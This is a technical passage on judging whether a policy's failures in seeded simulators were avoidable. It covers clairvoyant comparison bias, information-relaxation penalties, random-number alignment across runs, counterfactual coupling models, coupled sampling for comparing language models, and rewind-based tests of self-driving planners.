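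Even so, sampling can produce strong play. The bridge program GIB, which used 500 sampled deals, entered a card-play contest at the 1998 world championship against 34 of the best card players in the world. It led at the halfway mark and finished 12th, according to *Monte Carlo Methods*. The same article describes a characteristic weakness of the method, which tends to put off important decisions and gathers less information than other approaches might. Both problems arise because the method assumes that all the cards will be visible on the next turn, which would leave no reason to commit now or to give anything up to learn about the cards sooner.

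Comparing against a clairvoyant policy introduces the same bias. In the example where the driver could stop and look, the clairvoyant policy would never stop, because it is given the truck's position. The driver who sensibly stops crashes on 3% of draws. If one lane is always clear, the clairvoyant policy would survive all of those draws by driving on in that lane. The comparison counts the risk of stopping against the driver but gives no credit for the information gained by looking.

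Bridge theorists avoid the error by comparing strategies across the possible layouts of the hidden cards before choosing one. The Bridge World's *Theory of the Play of a Suit at Bridge* presents a problem as a table, with four possible layouts as rows and the available strategies as columns. Each cell gives the tricks won, and the bottom line gives each strategy's average. One strategy wins 2, 3, 3 or 4 tricks, depending on the layout, and averages 3.15, while the best strategy averages 3.4. The player has to choose a strategy without knowing the layout. A seed-bug oracle checks only whether any strategy does better in a single row.

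Several search methods build the player's ignorance into the program:

- *Information set Monte Carlo tree search* uses one search tree for all the sampled deals. As *MAPLE* describes it, each node stands for all the situations that the player can't distinguish, so the program has to make one choice for all of them.
- *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) keeps a set of strategies with their results across the deals. It drops a strategy only if another is at least as good on every deal and better on one. Given enough time, it eliminates strategy fusion.
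- *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays the clairvoyant analysis for a chosen number of steps and uses a different method until then. The paper counts the situations in which strategy fusion arises and proves that a longer delay never increases the count. In a finite game, a long enough delay brings it to zero.

A tester could apply the last idea to the side-road example by requiring the comparison policy to choose both its road and its lane without foresight. The policy would then have to accept a 10% risk on the main road, and the driver who took the exit would rightly look better.

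### Charging for foresight

Another remedy lets the clairvoyant policy see the future but penalizes it for using what it sees. Brown, Smith and Sun developed this approach, called *information relaxation*, in 2010. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) describes it as a simulation that samples an entire future, finds the best actions given full knowledge of it, and adds a penalty for using that knowledge.

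The penalty must satisfy one condition, which *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) states for problems where the aim is to keep costs low. For any policy that makes no use of the future, the penalty must average zero or less. Write z(π, r) for the penalty on policy π on seed r, and π\* for the best ordinary policy. On each seed, the clairvoyant policy now looks for the lowest value of F + z. On average it does at least as well as π\*, whose penalty adds nothing on average, so

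average of min[F(π, s, r) + z(π, r)] ≤ P\*(s).

A well-chosen penalty makes the two sides equal. In the two-lane example, the ideal penalty for a lane is its overall failure probability minus its actual result on that draw. For the left lane, the penalty is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 when the truck is there and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 when it isn't. The penalty must average zero over all draws, and it does. The table shows each result with the penalty added.

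| Draw | Share of draws | Left: result + penalty | Right: result + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on the left | 10% | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Truck on the right | 30% | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| No truck | 60% | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

Left now wins on every draw, including those where it crashes. The penalty cancels the luck in each result, so the clairvoyant policy gains nothing by switching lanes. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) likewise describes the ideal penalty as exactly equal to the extra profit gained from knowing the future.

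For problems with many steps, the penalty is a sum with one term per step. Each term is the expected value of the next state, given the action, minus the value of the state that actually followed. The values come from a function that estimates how much failure to expect from each state. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) explains that any such function gives a valid penalty, and that the true value function makes the bound exact.

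But the true function requires P\*(s) for every state, which the tester doesn't know. An approximate function still gives a lower limit on P\*(s), but a looser one. If the penalties in the two-lane example were half as large, the penalised average would be 0.06, which lies between the unpenalised clairvoyant rate of 0 and the true minimum of 0.10. A tester could then conclude that the fault of "always left" is at most 4 points, rather than the 10 allowed by the seed-bug count alone. A lower limit on P\*(s) can help to clear a policy, but it can't prove a fault.

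### When foresight is worth little

The clairvoyant gap is zero exactly when one ordinary policy matches the best result on almost every seed. If nothing random occurs after the start and the policy sees the whole state, foresight reveals nothing new. If the truck only ever blocks the right lane, the driver should go left on every draw and gains nothing from foresight. The gap is also zero if the driver always sees the truck in time to avoid it. If some draws end in a crash whatever anyone does, the clairvoyant policy fails on them too, so they don't add to the gap.

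Sinclair and colleagues studied how far foresight distorts decisions in problems where the randomness does not depend on the agent's actions. Their main example is a cloud provider that assigns *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers rented by customers, to physical servers. Where the provider puts one virtual machine has almost no effect on what customers request next. Researchers can therefore replay a recorded sequence of requests, called a *trace*, against any policy, and a *hindsight planner* can compute the best assignments for that trace.

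They analysed a policy that picks actions by hindsight optimisation. For each action, let the over-estimate be the value that the planner gives it minus its true value under the best ordinary policy. Sinclair and colleagues define the *hindsight bias* in a state as

(over-estimate for the action that hindsight optimisation picks) − (over-estimate for the truly best action).

This hindsight bias is unrelated to the psychological bias of the same name. If the planner overestimates both actions equally, the bias is zero and the choice is sound. In the side-road example, the planner estimates the chance of survival as 1.00 on the main road, where it is really 0.90, and correctly as 0.95 on the side road. The hindsight bias is the difference between the two overestimates, 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, and wrongly choosing the main road lowers the chance of survival by 0.05. Sinclair and colleagues prove that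 the total loss from using hindsight optimisation is at most the sum of the expected biases in the states that the resulting policy visits.

The hindsight bias differs from the clairvoyant gap. At the split, the gap is 10 points but the bias is zero. This is because hindsight optimisation averages over the draws before choosing a lane, while a same-seed comparison does not.

The loss is small for several practical problems. Sinclair and colleagues tested a hiring problem in which candidates arrive one at a time and the employer can accept 60 out of 100. Hindsight optimisation scored 49.85, against 49.9 for the best possible policy and 38.76 for accepting the first 60 candidates. It lost 2.7% with 10 candidates, and 4.5% on an airline booking problem with 100 requests. When randomly arriving items are packed into bins, the loss stays below a fixed limit however many items arrive.

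Hindsight optimisation is often too slow to run at every decision, so Sinclair and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate it, a method called *hindsight learning*. The training program runs the current network on a recorded trace and uses the hindsight planner to calculate how well each possible action could have turned out in each state the network reaches. It then adjusts the network to favour actions with good average results. On virtual machine requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the best network trained this way used 4.33 fewer servers on average than a standard packing rule, while a planner given all the requests in advance could save at most 4.96. The best ordinary policy must save between 4.33 and 4.96 servers, so the clairvoyant gap was at most about 0.6 of a server.

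None of this holds in general. Sinclair and colleagues also construct problems where the loss from hindsight optimisation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Even when the clairvoyant gap is very small, a single seed-bug isn't reliable evidence of a fault. Suppose the truck is a hundred times rarer, blocking the left lane on 0.1% of draws and the right lane on 0.3%. The gap falls to 0.1 percentage points, but every crash of "always left" is still a seed-bug, and the policy has no fault. The tester has to compare the gap with the policy's rate of seed-bugs, which here is also 0.1%.

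## Does the same seed give both policies the same events?

In the two-lane example, the truck stood in the same place whichever lane the driver chose. A simulator doesn't guarantee this, because a policy's actions can change which event each random number determines.

### One extra random number

Suppose a traffic simulator has a single random number generator. At each step, the simulator draws one number for every car near the agent, and a car brakes suddenly if its number is below 0.1. Policy A stays back and has two cars near it. Policy B starts by speeding up, which brings a third car near it before the simulator draws its first number. The table shows what the same five numbers control in each run.

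| Random number | Policy A's run | Policy B's run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Step 1, car 1 | Step 1, car 1 |
| 0.48 | Step 1, car 2 | Step 1, car 2 |
| 0.83 | Step 2, car 1 | Step 1, car 3 |
| 0.07 | Step 2, car 2 brakes | Step 2, car 1 brakes |
| 0.55 | Step 3, car 1 | Step 2, car 2 |

If car 2 is directly ahead, A may crash into it at step 2. In B's run, car 2 didn't brake at that step, because one extra draw shifted every later number by one place. B may therefore survive without handling car 2's braking any better than A.

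A shift like this can make one policy look better than another that drives identically. Suppose A fails on 10% of draws. B would act as A does in any situation, but its code also takes one number from the shared generator and discards it. B then meets practically unrelated traffic, so it survives about 90% of the seeds on which A fails. A tester would count those failures as avoidable, even if no driver could have avoided a crash in the traffic that A met.

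The size of a neural network can cause the same problem. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) name two main reasons why the same learning algorithm performs differently from run to run, which are the agent's random starting point, such as its initial network weights, and the stream of data it receives. If one random number generator supplies both, a larger network uses more random numbers for its weights, so the environment starts further along the sequence. Two networks of different sizes then get different events from the first step. This can also affect trained networks, because some programs fill a network with random weights before loading the trained ones.

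None of this biases the failure probabilities, since each policy is still tested on a fair sample of traffic. But the tester is comparing nearly unrelated runs, so if B survives the seed on which A failed, that shows little more than that B sometimes survives.

### Tying each number to its event

The simplest fix is to give the agent and the environment separate generators, as Gymnasium does with its separate seeds. The size of the network and the discarded number then no longer affect the traffic. This doesn't fix the example with the third car, because there the environment itself makes the extra draw.

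The simulator can fix that as well by computing each random number from the seed, the car, the kind of event and the time step. If car 2 brakes suddenly at step 2 in one run, it then does so in every run on that seed, however many other cars are nearby.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues built Starsim, a system of this kind for simulating disease, and describe it in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). Using *common random numbers* means comparing systems on the same random numbers to reduce noise in the estimated difference. Starsim follows every person in an artificial population. Most simulators of this type have a single central generator, but Starsim does not.

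1. Each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own stream of random numbers. The simulator converts the decision's name into a number and adds it to the seed, so two runs on one seed give the decision the same stream.
2. At time step k, the simulator returns every stream to its start and jumps it forward k times. It may draw from each stream only once per step, so an extra draw at one step can't shift the numbers at the next.
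3. Each person has a *slot*, which is a position in the list of numbers drawn. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 need a number, the simulator draws 22 numbers and uses the first, sixth and last.

Two runs may have different numbers of births, so giving each newborn the next free slot could put the same newborn in different slots in the two runs. Starsim instead draws each newborn's slot at random, using the parent's slot to find the random number. Two newborns may get the same slot and share traits such as sex. A wider range of slots makes this rarer, but the simulator then draws more numbers that it never uses. To determine whether an infection passes between two people, the simulator combines a number from each of them, so removing one person leaves the numbers for all other pairs unchanged.

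Klein and colleagues compared this design with a central generator in three tests, running each pair of scenarios on the same seeds. The first test simulated a package of treatments for severe bleeding after childbirth in a population of 100,000, using 250 seeds. The model contained no infections, so the package could only help. With aligned numbers, it always reduced maternal deaths. With the central generator, the random numbers lost their alignment. The resulting noise hid the benefit, and on some seeds more mothers died with the package than without it. The average results were the same under both designs.

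The second test introduced a vaccine against an infection that spreads through a fixed network of contacts. Alignment helped a great deal when 5% of people received the vaccine but only modestly when 90% did, because the two runs have less in common when the intervention is larger.

The third test compared continuing and ending a male circumcision programme that lowers men's risk of HIV. With the central generator, many seeds showed more infections when the programme continued. With aligned numbers, very few seeds did, but there were still some. Infections pass from person to person in this model, so a protective programme can set off a chain of events that ends in more infections. Alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the better option wins on every seed. Alignment also helped less over time. It reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted about 75-fold three years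 after the programme began, but only 1.4-fold after 50 years, because by then the programme had affected most of the population. Long driving runs may diverge in a similar way, because cars that react to the agent end up in different places even if their random numbers match.

Klein and colleagues warn that an existing simulator may need substantial redesign to work this way. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same event. If A reaches a junction at step 10 and B at step 12, a simulator that ties a truck's position to the time step might give them different trucks, while one that ties it to the junction would give both the same truck. Either choice can be reasonable.

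### When the same policy gets two different results

Even if both policies get exactly the same events, comparing them is of little use when a run doesn't repeat. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulated street where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. They searched for paths, weather conditions and times of day that led to a collision. Many of the collisions did not happen again under identical settings, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive after many tests. If a tester had replaced Apollo with another driver and seen no collision, the comparison would have shown very little, since Apollo might also have avoided the pedestrian on a second try.

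A restart can also fail to reproduce the original scene. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, studied language models that write programs to control a simulated robot arm. When a program failed, the simulator reset the scene and the model tried again. In the earliest comparisons, the layout could change between tries because of a limitation in how the simulator seeded object placement. The later experiments seed every reset, but Aphale and Singh warn that even this doesn't guarantee a bit-for-bit identical simulation.

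Their results also suggest how much the agent's own randomness can matter. In the main experiment, one method gave the model no feedback and just asked it for a new program. The model had failed 252 first attempts, some of them on the same scene and task, and it succeeded within five retries in 68.3% of these cases. Five independent attempts at its first-attempt success rate of 18.9% would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because the wording of the prompt changed slightly and some scenes may be harder than others. But many of the first failures were probably due to unlucky programs rather than scenes the model couldn't handle. If the model is the policy under test, another model's success on one of those scenes is weak evidence of a fault.

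Repeating a run is even harder when a language model also simulates the world. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a task in which an agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo over chat and tries to get them to assemble as many desk lamps as possible. A second language model simulates the workers, the shops and the city. In one early trial, its simulated workers needed the internet to find the client's street, so 14 finished lamps went undelivered. In another trial, the workers reached the street easily. Ahmed and Khalil therefore fixed many facts in advance, including the shops' stock and prices, and used the seed to choose the facts that the real workers had never observed.

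The results still varied widely. The agent Claude Opus 5.5 ran three times on each of five seeds without being given a page of hints. It delivered 8, 0 and 0 lamps on seed 13, and 0, 2 and 8 on seed 12. Differences between trials on the same seed accounted for 88% of the variance in lamp counts without the hints and 51% with them. The sample is small, but it shows how misleading one trial per seed can be. If success meant delivering at least five lamps, the first two trials on seed 13 would look like one policy succeeding where another failed, although both came from the same agent.

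The seed still mattered in some cases. In all three audited rounds, another agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, had its lamp heads wired too late on seed 11 and improvised stands on seed 14, even though Ahmed and Khalil had changed the simulator between rounds.

Before comparing two policies, the tester should run one policy twice on the same seed and compare the full event records step by step, not just the outcomes, because two different runs can both end in a crash. If the records differ, something the seed doesn't control is affecting the run, such as the agent's sampling, an unseeded reset or the timing of messages between programs. Matching records are some evidence that the run is repeatable, but they could match by luck, and a simulator that repeats itself on an idle computer may not do so on a busy one.

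A failure can recur even if the rerun doesn't match the original run in every detail. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested robots by deliberately introducing faults, and report that selected unsafe behaviours reappeared when they replayed the tests under controlled conditions. This shows that those behaviours weren't one-offs, but not that every chance event was the same in the replay.

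If the tester can't remove the remaining randomness, each policy has a failure rate on a given seed rather than a single result, so the tester has to run each policy several times on that seed. Suppose A and B each fail on half of their runs on seed r, independently of each other. If the tester runs each policy once, there is a one in four chance that A fails and B survives, even though they are equally good on that seed.

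To test whether an extra random draw by the agent changes the traffic, the tester can make the agent draw and discard a number, then check that the traffic stays the same. Running the same policy twice doesn't reveal such a change, because both runs make the same number of random draws. It also helps to run two different policies and compare events that neither can influence, such as the weather.

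### The same failure rates with different verdicts

Even if the simulator passes every check, its author still had to choose how the random events under one policy relate to those under the other. This relation, called the *coupling*, can change the verdict on a seed without changing either policy's failure probability.

In the original two-lane example, one truck blocked the left lane on 10% of draws and the right lane on 30%, and never blocked both. A rebuilt simulator could instead draw a single number U between 0 and 1 on each run.

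- If U is below 0.1, both lanes are blocked.
- If U is at least 0.1 but below 0.3, only the right lane is blocked.
- Otherwise both lanes are clear.

The left lane still fails on 10% of draws and the right lane on 30%. A driver who chooses a lane and learns only whether the car crashes can't tell the two simulators apart, no matter how many trips they make. But in the rebuilt version, the right lane fails on every seed where the left lane fails. A third version could draw a separate number for each lane. The table compares all three.

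| Simulator | Only left fails | Only right fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Separate number for each lane | 7% | 27% | 3% |
| One shared number | 0% | 20% | 10% |

In every row, right fails 20 percentage points more often than left. "Always left" is the best policy in all three simulators and has no fault. Yet the share of its crashes that are seed-bugs is 100% in the first simulator, 70% in the second, and 0% in the third.

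With failure probabilities of 10% for left and 30% for right, the limits from Kallus's table mean that left alone can fail on 0% to 10% of seeds, and right alone on 20% to 30%. The one-truck and shared-number simulators are at opposite ends of both ranges. Depending on the coupling, going right could have avoided anywhere from none to all of the crashes on the left. Going left would have avoided at least two thirds of the crashes on the right, and possibly all of them, so the worse policy has avoidable crashes under every coupling.

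The clairvoyant gap also depends on the coupling. It is 10 points with one truck but zero with one shared number, because the left lane is then clear whenever the right lane is.

The shared number also has a useful property. Suppose each choice fails exactly when U is below its own failure probability. If A fails on a seed and B survives, then U is below P(A, s) and at least P(B, s), so

P(B, s) ≤ U < P(A, s).

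With such a simulator, a single discordant seed proves that A has a fault. But to build it, the author must already know the failure probability of each choice, which leaves little to test. A run with many steps can still be worth testing, because the author may know the probability of each event without knowing how often the whole run will fail.

The right coupling depends on the road. A single truck can't block both lanes, but a flood might always reach the right lane first because it is lower. Crash rates for each lane fit either explanation. Footage of both lanes could show which is correct, because it includes what happened in the lane the driver didn't take.

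### Why transition probabilities don't settle what would have happened

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) begins with the test for fault in medical malpractice, which requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach in the standard of care. A same-seed comparison applies this kind of test to a policy.

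Transition probabilities can show how often patients would survive under another treatment, but not whether a particular patient who died would have lived. That depends on what caused the death and whether the same cause would have mattered under the other treatment. A claim about what would have happened is a *counterfactual*.

Researchers answer such questions with a *structural causal model*, a set of fixed rules that compute each outcome from its known causes and some hidden random numbers. Given the hidden numbers, the rules can produce an outcome for any action. A seeded simulator is one such model, and its seed supplies the hidden numbers. Many different models give the same transition probabilities but different counterfactuals.

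An example from Oberst and Sontag has four possible outcomes and two actions.

| Outcome | Probability under the first action | Probability under the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to sample from such a list is to lay the outcomes end to end between 0 and 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and pick the outcome whose stretch contains a random number U. Suppose the first action leads to outcome 2. If the programmer lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, U must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same U would have given outcome 3 under the second action. If the programmer lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, U lies in the same range, but the second action would have given outcome 4.

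Suppose that outcomes 2 and 3 are crashes and outcome 4 is a safe arrival. The second action would also have led to a crash with the first order, but would have avoided it with the second. Changing the order of a list in the code therefore turns the failure into a seed-bug without changing any probability.

Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unintuitive because the result changes from 2 to 3 even though the second action leaves outcome 2 equally likely and makes outcome 3 less likely. They propose a condition, *counterfactual stability*, to exclude such answers. Under this condition, the result can change from i to j only if the probability of j is multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of i. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result can change from 2 to 4 but not to 3.

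They then describe a sampling method that always meets this condition, the *Gumbel-max* model.

1. For each outcome j, draw a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g_j = −log(−log u_j).
2. Add g_j to the logarithm of the outcome's probability under the chosen action.
3. Select the outcome with the highest total.

For a different action, the model keeps the noise and changes only the probabilities. Another outcome can replace the original one only if its probability has grown relative to the original's. The method can reproduce any list of probabilities, but we can't confirm from data alone that real outcomes are produced this way.

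The Gumbel-max model gives the same results for the two-lane road as the shared-number simulator. Going right makes a crash more likely and survival less likely, so in the model anyone who crashed on the left would also have crashed on the right. On a road with one truck, a driver who crashed on the left would have survived on the right. This violates counterfactual stability, even though that property may sound like common sense.

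Counterfactual runs can still help a tester find mistakes, because even wrong predictions can point to cases worth inspecting. Oberst and Sontag used a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy. They removed blood sugar and diabetes from the records, learned a model of the disease from what was left, and trained a new policy on that model. Standard evaluation methods and the counterfactual runs both wrongly rated the new policy above the original. In the counterfactual runs, about 10% of the patients, all of whom had died, would most likely have survived under the new policy. A close look at one of these cases showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model had no information about blood sugar.

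### Bounding the answer instead of choosing a model

If nobody knows the coupling, another approach is to calculate the range of answers that the transition probabilities allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for single steps and then combine the results over a run. They consider every rule that assigns a next state to each pair of state and action. With three states and one action, there are 27 such rules. A causal model gives each rule a probability, and these probabilities must together reproduce the known transition probabilities. The bounds are the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities among all such models.

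In their small example, an agent moves from state 0 to state 1. From state 1, the ordinary probabilities of moving to state 0 and state 2 are 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent had started in state 1 instead, the transition probabilities would allow the counterfactual probability of each move to be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives exact values of 0.35 and 0.65, but that precision comes from the choice of model.

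Earlier methods for finding such bounds had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the size of the decision process. Lally and colleagues instead derive exact formulas for the bounds, then look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the compatible models.

Wide bounds become less useful as a run gets longer, so they add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that an observed outcome can't be less likely in the counterfactual case than it would ordinarily be, and a possible outcome that wasn't observed can't be more likely. In the small example, these assumptions narrow the answers to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max figure of 0.65 violates the second condition of monotonicity because it is above 0.6.

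Lally and colleagues call these assumptions reasonable, but the one-truck road violates monotonicity as well. After a crash on the left, survival was possible but did not happen, so monotonicity limits the chance of surviving on the right to its ordinary value of 70%. The actual chance on that road is 100%. Adding stability lowers the calculated chance to zero. A tester who relies on narrow bounds has to justify the assumptions behind them from knowledge of the road rather than from crash rates.

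*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to cases where each transition probability is known only within a range. Probabilities that a tester estimates from limited data are uncertain, and even exact probabilities would not determine the counterfactual.

A tester with a simulator can always run B on seed r and get a definite answer. But if the bounds are wide, that answer depends mostly on how the simulator assigns its random numbers.

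### Comparing language models on the same seed

The same issue arises when testers compare language models. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues propose giving two models the same random noise at each position in the text (*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, 2025). Two identical models then give identical answers. With separate noise, one might answer a question correctly and the other incorrectly, and a tester could mistake this for a real difference between the models.

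In practice, the tester runs both models with the same random seed, which requires no extra computation. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses a Gumbel-max sampler by default, so a tester who sets the seed there may be using the Gumbel-max coupling without having chosen it.

Coupling changes which answers the tester compares, but not how often each model gives each answer. The difference in average accuracy therefore stays the same, though the tester may need fewer samples to measure it, up to 75% fewer in these experiments. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling makes the measured difference less noisy in two cases: when both models choose between two one-token answers under a stable sampler, and when two sufficiently similar models give one-token answers under a Gumbel-max sampler. The alignment problem returns with longer answers because the sampler's noise is tied to positions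 in the text. If one model adds a word near the beginning, the same noise will influence different parts of the two answers. The method also assumes that the models share a vocabulary.

Coupling matters more when testers rank models by how often a judge prefers one answer to another, as the sailor's two routes show. When both boats face the same wind, route 1 is faster on 51% of draws. When each boat has its own wind, route 1 is faster only if both winds blow from the west, which happens on 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, of draws. Giving each boat its own wind doesn't change either route's average time, but it makes route 2 win more often than route 1.

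Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that rankings of more than two language models can change in this way, even with unlimited samples. They also found that coupling changed win rates on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They conclude that a model's apparent advantage under the usual method may come from the randomness of text generation. But a coupled win rate also depends on the sampler, and a different coupling could give another result. Coupling does not affect average accuracy, which depends only on how often each model is right.

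## Which policy should the failing one be compared with?

A failure of the tested policy A is a seed-bug if some other policy survives the same seed. In practice, a tester can compare A with only a limited set of policies, and calls the failure avoidable if at least one of them survives. Adding a policy to the set can change a failure's classification from unavoidable to avoidable but never the reverse, so the result depends partly on how many alternatives the tester tries.

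Suppose A fails on a seed and each comparison policy has a 20% chance of surviving it, independently of the others. With one comparison policy, the tester calls the failure avoidable 20% of the time. With ten, at least one survives 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the tester calls the failure avoidable that often even if each of the ten fails on 80% of all seeds and is far worse than A.

### Searching for any surviving sequence of actions

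The most permissive test allows a comparison with any sequence of actions that survives. On a fixed seed, each sequence always produces the same outcome, so a program can search for one that survives.

1. Save the complete simulator state at every step, including the random number generator's place in its sequence.
2. Take one action after another until the run succeeds or fails.
3. After a failure, return to the latest step that still has an untried action, and continue from there.

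*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind by Tappler and colleagues. The search backtracks until it finds a run that solves the task, and also identifies states that lead into danger.

If the program tries every sequence of actions and none survives, no policy could have avoided the failure on that seed. But a complete search is rarely feasible. The Highway game has five actions, which allow about 95 trillion sequences over 20 steps. If the search runs out of time before finding a sequence that survives, the failure may still have been avoidable.

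A surviving sequence is weak evidence of a fault because it may brake for a truck before any driver could have seen the truck. This test therefore includes the whole clairvoyant gap. A sequence can also take a different action when the car returns to the same state later in the run, which no policy in this report's sense can do.

The tester can reduce this advantage by restricting the search, for example by limiting the number of changed decisions, as Jain and colleagues do, or by making the alternative copy A until shortly before the crash.

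### Rewinding to just before the crash

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) used this second approach to test a *planner*, the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car moves. Their planner adjusted the car's speed to the traffic around it but did not steer. The car drove through simulated junctions without traffic lights, always behind another car. In one of the two scenes, an oncoming car turned across its path, and in the other, a car came from the side.

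Their simulator has no chance events during a run. The starting positions and the policy driving the other cars determine everything that the planner meets, so together they play the part of the seed. If the planner crashes at step n, the tester restarts the simulation from step

n − ⌈ρ/Δt⌉,

where ρ is the reaction time, Δt is the length of a step, and the brackets mean rounding up. Nishiyama and colleagues set ρ to 2 seconds and Δt to 0.1 seconds, so they went back 20 steps. They then applied two definitions:

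- A crash is a *planner-specific avoidable failure* if the same planner, with at least one other setting of its parameters, finishes the run from that step without failing.
- A crash is a *generic avoidable failure* if a separate driver, trained for safety, finishes the run from that step without failing.

For the first definition, a search program tried 100 settings of three parameters, which control the planner's braking and the angle within which it takes other cars into account.

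The second definition needs a safe driver. Full braking is not always safe, because a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Nishiyama and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate a *threat function*, the probability of failure if the car takes a particular action and follows a baseline policy afterwards. Their baseline policy chose every action at random. At each step, the safe driver samples 30 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated threat. The threat estimate is a rough guide, since a situation in which random driving nearly always ends in a crash may still have a safe way out.

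The team combined 300 starting arrangements with 50 policies for the other cars, which gave 15,000 tests per scene. They did this once with 50 policies that drove alike and once with 50 chosen to drive differently from one another.

| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes in 15,000 tests | Another setting avoids it | Only the safe driver avoids it | Neither avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
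| Oncoming car turns | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Over all four rows, another setting avoided 241 of the 511 crashes, or 47%. Adding the safe driver to the comparison raises the avoidable share of the same crashes to 74%. The 100 settings and the safe driver all failed to avoid the remaining 134 crashes, but another policy might avoid some of them.

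If another planner setting avoids the crash, engineers have a change to try. In one run, the car ahead stopped suddenly in a turn. The planner braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because its angle of attention was too narrow. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could affect the planner's driving elsewhere. The search program chose each setting after the crash happened, so the setting may do badly in other tests. To find out whether a setting is better overall, the tester would have to keep it unchanged across all 15,000 tests and count the crashes it causes as well as those it avoids.

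Crashes that only the safe driver avoids are harder to interpret, because the safe driver can steer and the planner can't. Some of these crashes may result from the planner's inability to steer rather than from a bad decision.

### How far back to rewind

Whether a failure counts as a fault can depend on how far back the test rewinds. The tested car had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needed 2 metres to stop from top speed. Suppose it drives at top speed into a stationary obstacle without braking. Rewinding half a second from the impact puts the car 1 metre from the obstacle, too close to stop, while rewinding two seconds puts it 4 metres away, where it can stop with 2 metres to spare.

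With a complete search over action sequences, rewinding further never makes an avoidable failure unavoidable, because a sequence can copy A's actions up to the later restart point and then avoid the failure from there. A single comparison policy that succeeds from the later point can still fail from the earlier one, because it might drive differently during the extra seconds and run into something else.

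A short rewind can miss earlier mistakes. If a car has been following too closely for a minute, a crash may be impossible to avoid in the last two seconds, so a two-second rewind will make it look unavoidable even though the planner caused it. Nishiyama and colleagues avoided rewinding far because the new run could then differ completely from the one that ended in the crash. A tester can try several rewind lengths and report the latest step from which the comparison policy avoids a crash.

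In a simulator with chance events, the tester must also restore the random number generator to the state it had at that step. Setting the seed to r again would restart the generator's sequence from the beginning, so the comparison policy would face different events.

### Whether the other road users react

Nishiyama and colleagues let the other cars respond to the new driver after the rewind. Many testers instead replay recorded traffic, in which every other car follows its original path. This works well when the policy hardly influences events, as with the requests for virtual machines that Sinclair and colleagues replayed. On a road, replay can bias the comparison in either direction. If the comparison policy brakes earlier than A did, a recorded car behind it may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If a recorded pedestrian stepped back because A was approaching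 fast, they will step back for a slower car too, which may make the comparison policy look safer than it is.

Reactive traffic avoids these errors but depends on how well the simulator models other drivers. When the car came from the side, replacing the similar drivers with diverse ones raised crashes from 23 to 235 with the same planner. In some of the unavoidable crashes, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested car. This would be unusual on a real road, so these crashes are weak evidence about the planner.

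### A challenger trained on the policy's own runs

Tuning parameters is difficult when the tested policy is a large neural network, and a tester may not have a second policy. He et al. built a system called Delta that trains one. A fuzzer spends two hours looking for starting states from which the tested agent fails, and Delta records every run. Delta then uses *offline reinforcement learning* to train a second agent, the *challenger*, from these recordings alone. The challenger can outperform the tested agent by combining good stretches from different runs.

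Delta then spends another two hours comparing the two agents.

1. It picks a stored starting state, favouring those with a high score.
2. It changes this state slightly at random.
3. It runs both agents from the new state and adds up the rewards each one earns.
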